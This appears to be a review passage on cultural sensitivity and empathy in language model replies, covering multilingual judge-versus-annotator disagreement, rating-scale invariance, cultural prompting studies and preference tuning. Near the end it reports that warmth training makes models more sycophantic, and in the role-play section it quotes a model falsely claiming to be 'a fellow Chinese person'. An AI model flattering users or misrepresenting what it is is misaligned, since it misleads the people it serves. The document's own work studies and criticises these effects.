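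Over the whole joint test, the judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese verdicts, 15.0% of Telugu, 10.6% of Mandarin, 8.9% of Farsi, 8.3% of French and 6.7% of Korean. The rate was at most 5% in Cantonese, English, Kiswahili and Malay. The amount of training data can't explain this order, since far more text exists in Japanese than in Kiswahili. Differences between the tests may partly explain it. Prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its rules caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that had them, and the Cantonese test didn't include them.

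In Farsi, a flat refusal can seem impolite, so the models often explained the problem first or offered a legal alternative, and sometimes never stated the refusal. The judge recognised refusals only at the start of a reply, so it missed those phrased to suit Persian custom.

### Why the same mark can mean different things

Replacing the judge with people from each country brings a different problem, because people in different countries may use the same rating scale differently. Some groups tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, and some avoid the ends of the scale, habits that psychologists call response styles. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than students in the United States and Canada.

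People also judge by comparison with those around them, which Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) called the reference-group effect. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires did not show the difference. Japanese people rate their own collectivism against other Japanese people, and Canadians against other Canadians, so both may score near the middle. The expected difference grew when the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with.

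The same could happen with empathy. A rater with reserved friends might find a model's reply very warm, while one with more effusive friends might find the same reply cool.

Two groups' averages are comparable only if the scale has measurement invariance, meaning that replies of equal quality get equal marks on average in both groups. A simple model of a rating is

$$\text{rating} = \tau + \lambda \times \text{quality}$$

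Here *τ* (tau) is the group's starting point, and *λ* (lambda) is how much its ratings rise when quality rises by one point. Suppose *τ* is 0 and *λ* is 1 in country A, but *τ* is 1 and *λ* is 0.5 in country B, where people avoid the ends of the scale.

| Reply | True quality | Rating in A | Rating in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good human reply | 5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Model's reply | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Poor reply | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

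The model's replies are equally good in both countries, but they are rated 4.0 in A and only 3.0 in B. Subtracting the model's rating from the human one doesn't solve the problem, because the gap is 1.0 in A and 0.5 in B, which makes the model look closer to human quality in B. If raters also score a poor reply, the researcher can calculate where the model's rating falls on a scale from 0 (the poor reply) to 1 (the human reply). That is (4.0 − 1.0) / (5.0 − 1.0) in A and (3.0 − 1.5) / (3.5 − 1.5) in B, or 0.75 in both.

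This works only if the good reference replies are equally good in both countries and the poor ones equally poor, and someone who knows both countries has to judge that. In real ratings, too, the gap between two groups can depend on the quality of what they rate. On the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, for example, Chinese and English-speaking participants differed mainly in how they rated unempathic systems.

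Psychologists test for invariance by asking many people several questions about the same quality and checking whether the answers are related in the same way in each group. SPLIT had one rater, who gave one score per quality, so its data can't be tested this way. Using the same rater for both languages avoids differences between raters from two countries, but a bilingual rater may still apply a different standard in each language.

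Raters can also choose the better of two replies instead of scoring each one. This removes the effect of most response styles, because the same person's habits affect both replies. The results show which model Ukrainians prefer in Ukrainian, but not whether models serve them as well as they serve English speakers.

### Choosing raters

In-culture raters come from the culture a reply is meant for, but sharing a language or nationality may not make someone a suitable rater. Familiarity with the dialect also matters, and age may too. Lee and colleagues' raters for Korean replies were all in their late twenties, and their parents might have rated the same replies differently. Studies that compare languages often need bilingual raters, who may be more used to English ways of comforting than other speakers of their language are. The review of judges recommends that researchers report which population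 their raters represent, how well they know the language and what expertise they have.

The institutes had few annotators for most languages and only one for Farsi. South Korea had four reviewers, but they often disagreed strongly and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. A French and an English annotator read similar replies about disabling copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the reply was detailed enough to act on. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences between the replies.

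The annotators could also see the judge's verdict before giving their own. Someone working through hundreds of replies may simply accept it, so the true disagreement rates may be higher than those reported. Japan's team recommended hiding the verdict and the name of the model in future.

The institutes later tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that judges disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases for one model and 23% to 41% for another, depending on the language. The UK AI Security Institute says that in most languages the judges were more lenient than people. The models and tasks differed from those in the first test, so the higher rates don't show that judges have become worse.

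Raters who join a project only to mark replies can do little about a bad prompt. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the first joint test on these grounds. Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. However, the institutes discussed the definitions as they worked and added a "not applicable" label for replies that fitted neither category. After the problem with *The Waste Land*, the Canadian team urged the institutes to consider region and culture when choosing prompts for the next test.

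## Can prompting or training make replies more sensitive and empathetic?

Developers can change how a model replies by adding instructions to the prompt or by training the model further. Anyone can easily try adding instructions, while training changes the model for all its users. Studies since 2024 have reported gains from both, but some of the results are hard to interpret because the test shares material with the prompt or the training data.

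### Naming a country in a survey

Much of the early evidence on cultural prompting comes from value surveys. In the 2024 version of Tao and colleagues' map study, cultural prompting brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to those of local people for 71% to 81% of countries and territories, depending on the model. For the rest, it made no difference or moved the answers further away. In Khan and colleagues' later test, the models' answers stayed far from those of the people they were told to imitate.

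Even when a cultural prompt changes a model's answers in the right direction, the change may have little to do with culture. *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses* (Xie, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Mukherjee and colleagues, which found that cultural prompts changed models' answers whether or not the question was about culture, and suggested that the effect might be a placebo. If mentioning Egypt in the prompt changes a model's answer to an arithmetic problem, a change in its answer about family duty is weak evidence that it used information about Egypt.

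### Three ways to ask for a translation

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) point out in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* that a model could accept hierarchy on a questionnaire and still write a blunt e-mail to a superior. They therefore tested prompting on workplace e-mails. Native speakers of American English wrote five messages from an employee to a supervisor, one each to ask for a deadline extension, decline an event outside working hours, disagree with a timeline, apologise for sending wrong data and thank the supervisor for approving a proposal.

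GPT-4.5 translated each e-mail into Japanese with three different prompts. The first contained only a request for a translation. The second included the context, an American subordinate writing to a Japanese supervisor, and a request for a polite tone. The third added rules of Japanese business etiquette, such as using the supervisor's surname and job title. Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations on scales from 1 to 7.

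| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Writer and reader described | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette rules added | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both longer prompts produced a significantly better tone than the first, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. So someone who knows nothing about Japanese etiquette may get most of the benefit just by saying who will read the message. However, the second prompt also told the model that the reader outranks the writer. That might have improved a translation into any language, so the gain may not be purely cultural.

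The prompts also affected the wording of the translations. With the first prompt, GPT-4.5 kept first names and added the honorific *-san* or *-sama*. It switched to surnames with the second prompt and to job titles with the third. With the longer prompts, it also wrote stronger apologies and left out phrases that thanked the supervisor in advance for agreeing. Directness hardly changed, even though the third prompt explained that Japanese business communication is often indirect.

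The etiquette rules may have made one translation less accurate. In the English e-mail, an employee asks for an extension because a dashboard is out of date, and a colleague is responsible for the dashboard. The translation adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Such self-criticism is a Japanese courtesy, but the original contains no such admission. The raters never saw the English e-mails, so their scores don't measure whether the more polite translations were still faithful.

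### One added sentence for caregivers

Adapting a comforting reply to a culture involves more than changing forms of address. In December 2025, Xie and colleagues tested cultural prompting on replies to Chinese American family caregivers. Six community partners who knew such caregivers well wrote 144 messages in Chinese, and the researchers kept 45 that were rich in cultural context. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered them in the role of a therapist.

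For half of the replies, the prompt included one extra sentence, also in Chinese, instructing the model to consider the caregivers' Chinese background and to use language, values and communication styles that would resonate with them. The 36 raters had lived in the United States for 21 years on average, and most had a graduate degree. They scored samples of replies without knowing which prompt or model had produced them. The empathy score used the three components of EPITOME.

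| Model and prompt | Cultural competence (1–7) | Cultural relevance (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Raters who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.01 | 2.96 | 3.52 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, cultural prompt | 5.00 | 3.63 | 3.94 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.08 | 2.98 | 3.39 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, cultural prompt | 4.26 | 3.22 | 3.41 | 8 |

GPT-4o improved significantly on all three scales, while DeepSeek-V3 did not improve significantly on any. The researchers had developed the rest of the prompt with GPT models, which may have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. With the cultural prompt, GPT-4o also wrote longer replies than DeepSeek.

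One caregiver was struggling with a decision about their mother. Without the extra sentence, GPT-4o called the decision difficult, said that uncertainty was normal and asked about the biggest concern. With the extra sentence, it praised the caregiver's sense of duty and filial piety before asking what was causing the most stress. Mentioning filial piety is easier to defend here, where the message is about a duty to a parent, than in Llama's replies to Confucian personas, where it looked like stereotyping.

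The study can't show whether the prompt would also make the model bring up filial piety where it isn't relevant, because the researchers had removed messages with little cultural content, such as one from a caregiver who gets a headache whenever the hospital bills arrive. They also didn't test a control sentence that told the model to consider each caregiver's situation carefully but didn't mention China. That would show how much of the gain comes from mentioning culture and how much from asking the model to pay attention.

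Xie and colleagues argue that GPT-4o's replies seemed more empathetic because they fitted the raters' culture better. For each rater, they took the rise in the empathy score (Δ*E*) and the rise in the relevance score (Δ*R*) and fitted a straight line:

$$\Delta E = 0.05 + 0.54\,\Delta R$$

Relevance rose by 0.67 points on average, so the line predicts a rise in empathy of about 0.41, close to the actual 0.42. The rise of 0.05 it predicts when relevance doesn't change is too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the researchers' explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that people who like a reply rate it higher on every scale. The paper also says that cultural responsiveness accounts for 40% to 50% of the improvement in empathy, but those percentages seem to be the share of the variation between raters that the line explains.

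### Role-play, guidelines and annotations

*Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving a model cultural information. Its data set, CultureCare, contains 462 Reddit posts by people in distress, selected from 9,160 through filters and manual review: 110 from Arabic culture, 141 from Chinese, 119 from German and 92 from Jewish. The researchers classified posts by the culture the writer identified with, rather than by language or nationality. In each post, an annotator from the same culture marked the phrases that expressed distress and those that referred to a value, norm or other part of the culture.

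The baseline prompt told the model to reply as a Reddit user. The researchers then tried four additions:

- **Role-play** told the model to reply as somebody from the poster's culture.
- **Guidelines** gave it seven principles based on the Cross-Cultural Counselling Inventory, a questionnaire for assessing counsellors.
- **Annotations** gave it the phrases that the annotators had marked, with an explanation of each type.
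- **The combined prompt** used role-play, the annotations and four of the guidelines.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored the replies from 1 to 5 on emotional support (E in the table) and cultural awareness (C). Emotional support covers empathy and helpfulness, and cultural awareness covers three criteria from the counselling inventory.

| Prompt | Aya 8B, E | Aya 8B, C | Qwen 7B, E | Qwen 7B, C | Llama 8B, E | Llama 8B, C |
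|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.58 | 3.37 | 4.15 | 3.12 | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| Role-play | 4.58 | 3.51 | 4.07 | 3.26 | 3.99 | 3.61 |
| Guidelines | 4.76 | 3.69 | 4.44 | 3.30 | 4.41 | 3.49 |
| Annotations | 4.79 | 3.59 | 4.36 | 3.34 | 4.35 | 3.44 |
| Combined | 4.85 | 4.16 | 4.18 | 3.53 | 4.31 | 3.77 |

For Aya-Expanse-8B, the average of the two scores rose from 3.98 to 4.05 with role-play and to 4.51 with the combined prompt. For Qwen, the guidelines alone gave the highest average, 3.87, compared with 3.85 for the combined prompt. With both Qwen and Llama, the combined prompt gave the highest score for cultural awareness but a lower score for emotional support than the guidelines alone, perhaps because replies that said more about the poster's culture said less about their feelings.

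Liu and colleagues conclude that role-play did worse than guidelines or annotations on both scores. That is true of Aya and the small Qwen, but role-play gave Llama a higher cultural awareness score than either alternative. It also did so for the versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters, though for Llama it beat guidelines by only 0.01.

Role-play can also make a model say something false. In one adapted reply, the model told a distressed poster, "As a fellow Chinese person, I know depression isn't always understood". People may find that comforting until they learn that a program wrote it.

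### The same checklist in the prompt and the score

The guidelines and the judge's cultural criteria come from the same inventory and use nearly the same words. The guidelines instructed the model to show knowledge of the poster's culture, to understand the sociopolitical system and its effect on the poster, and to see the problem in its cultural context. The judge scored replies on exactly those three points, so the guidelines gave the model instructions for scoring well that the baseline prompt did not.

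This may have inflated the gains from the guidelines and the combined prompt. The prompt with annotations is a fairer test because it doesn't list the criteria. It raised the cultural score of the three small models by 0.20 to 0.22 points, compared with 0.41 to 0.79 for the combined prompt.

The criteria may also reward replies for mentioning culture. With the baseline prompt, all three models had their lowest cultural scores on the German posts (2.54 to 2.67), which is surprising for models with a Western lean. The scoring guide may explain this, because it gives culturally neutral support only a 3 for cultural context. If a German writes about their parents' divorce, a reply can suit them well and still lose marks because it doesn't mention German culture.

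A reply can mention a person's culture and still not fit the person. In one post, a 17-year-old from Sudan says that stigma rules out therapy and that boxing might help with his anger. The paper's example of an adapted reply says that Arab men are expected to be stoic and suggests talking to a trusted relative or friend. A Reddit user told him that boxing was a great outlet and asked whether he could find a discreet therapist. The Reddit user's reply takes the stigma into account without generalizing about Arab men.

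### What people thought of the adapted replies

Liu and colleagues also asked two people from each culture to pick the best replies to 30 posts per model. With three models and four cultures, this gave 12 comparisons of the prompts. For cultural awareness, the combined prompt came first in eight and annotations in four. For emotional support, annotations came first in five, the combined prompt in four and guidelines in three, so role-play alone did not come first on either measure.

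These results support using annotations, but not the size of the gain in the judge's scores for the combined prompt. Aya had the largest gain in those scores, yet raters from three of the four cultures preferred the replies it wrote with annotations alone. The raters' instructions also repeated the judge's cultural criteria and gave, as an example of a good reply, one that claimed to share the poster's background.

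The researchers used Kendall's τ to compare how people and the judge ranked the five prompts. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. For cultural awareness, the average τ over the three models was 0.60 for Arabic, 0.47 for Chinese, 0.27 for Jewish and −0.40 for German culture. The judge therefore predicts the German raters' preferences poorly.

Annotations are also difficult to use in practice, because people wrote them by hand for each post. A chatbot would have to find the cultural signals itself, and models often miss these signals or fail to act on them.

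Two clinical psychologists evaluated 200 replies from adapted models and Reddit users. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies would not add to the poster's distress, compared with 28% of the Reddit replies. They saw cultural understanding in 67% of the models' replies and partial understanding in another 31%. They would use 46% to train therapists without changes and another 42% after revision.

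The Reddit replies set a low standard, though. They were the top-voted comments, but the data set's annotators rated their empathy at only 2.77 out of 5 on average. The psychologists did not compare adapted replies with unadapted ones, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the adaptation helped. The psychologists also agreed only weakly on the full scales, with a kappa of 0.21 for cultural understanding and 0.09 for whether a reply would add to distress. Agreement was much higher when the researchers merged similar answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

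### Training on better and worse answers

Training can change how a model behaves without any special prompt. *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The aim was to stop small models from producing culturally harmful answers, such as ones that endorse a stereotype. The data cover 11 cultures, using language as a proxy for culture.

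A language model wrote hostile questions based on topics from the World Values Survey, and seven students per culture checked them. One question was how "Arab xenophobia" keeps Arabs from embracing new ideas. The global test repeats the same 74 questions for each of 11 cultures, for a total of 814. The local test has 348 questions written for particular cultures. GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged whether each answer was harmful, and human experts decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

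The training set used different questions, more than 18,000 in all. In some pairs of answers, the better one was a safe answer from a Llama model and the worse one was a harmful answer that Mistral-7B wrote on request. In others, both answers were safe and GPT-4 chose between them. The paper describes the data as feedback from diverse annotators, but models wrote the answers to the hostile questions and largely determined which answers counted as better.

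Banerjee and colleagues tried two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also trains the model to reproduce the better answer, and it compares the two answers by their odds. If $P_b$ and $P_w$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the better and worse answers, adjusted for length, the odds ratio is

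$$\frac{P_b/(1-P_b)}{P_w/(1-P_w)}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the odds are 1.5 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 6. Training increases this ratio. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers before and after each method.

| Model and test | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4B, global | 9.34 | 32.56 | 3.07 |
| Mistral-7B, global | 17.69 | 14.74 | 3.07 |
| Llama 2 7B, global | 36.12 | 11.55 | 1.23 |
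| Phi 4B, local | 35.64 | 56.40 | 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B, local | 71.96 | 38.67 | 2.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, local | 34.99 | 14.11 | 2.17 |

Training with ORPO cut harmful output from Mistral-7B from 71.96% to 2.35% on the local test and from 17.69% to 3.07% on the global one. The paper's headline result, a fall from 71.96% to 3.07%, wrongly compares the starting figure from the local test with the final figure from the global test. DPO made Phi considerably worse on both tests, so the training data alone did not guarantee an improvement.

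### Does the gain hold outside its own test?

The test questions were new to the models, but the researchers had made them in much the same way as the training questions. Llama Guard 2 both checked which training answers were safe and helped score the test, so the models may have learned partly to write what Llama Guard 2 accepts.

A model could also do well on this test by refusing to answer. In the 2024 preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, however, ORPO training barely changed how often Mistral-7B refused harmless questions on XSTest (5.22% before training and 5.24% after). Its general knowledge, measured by the MMLU exam, was also nearly unchanged, with a score of 62.0% before training and 61.9% after.

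Neither check concerns culture, and the researchers did not try the tuned models on another cultural benchmark. GPT-4 rated the replies after ORPO 4.8 out of 5 for empathy and 4.5 for cultural sensitivity, but the paper gives no such scores for the original models. The result shows that training can stop small models from going along with insults to a culture, but not that they would notice when a custom matters to an ordinary request. For example, a tuned model could still help someone write a card to go with chrysanthemums for a French friend without mentioning that the flowers are associated with funerals in France.

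### What training for warmth can cost

Training a model to sound kinder may make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (July 2025) that such training also makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Their instructions for making answers warmer required keeping all factual details and technical accuracy while adding reassurance, encouragement and validation of the user's feelings. Preserving the facts in each example evidently did not keep the trained models equally reliable.

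One possible reason is that people seldom correct someone while comforting them, so a model that learns a warm tone may also learn to avoid corrections. If so, a developer would need to include examples that are warm but still contradict the user.

Tests of empathy may miss the problem because they can give high scores to harmful validation. In Xie and colleagues' example, the culturally prompted GPT-4o told the caregiver, "No matter your decision, it reflects your care for your mother." The same reply would also reassure a caregiver whose decision put the mother in danger. Developers who train a model for warmth should therefore also test it, before and after the training, on messages in which users state a false belief or propose a bad plan.

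The instructions for warmth also describe only one way of being warm, which is to write informally, as if speaking to a trusted friend, and to use "we" to create closeness. In Tenzer and colleagues' e-mails, a Japanese supervisor would expect a surname, a title and an apology. A model that learned the informal style and used it everywhere could seem warmer to many English speakers but ruder to that supervisor.
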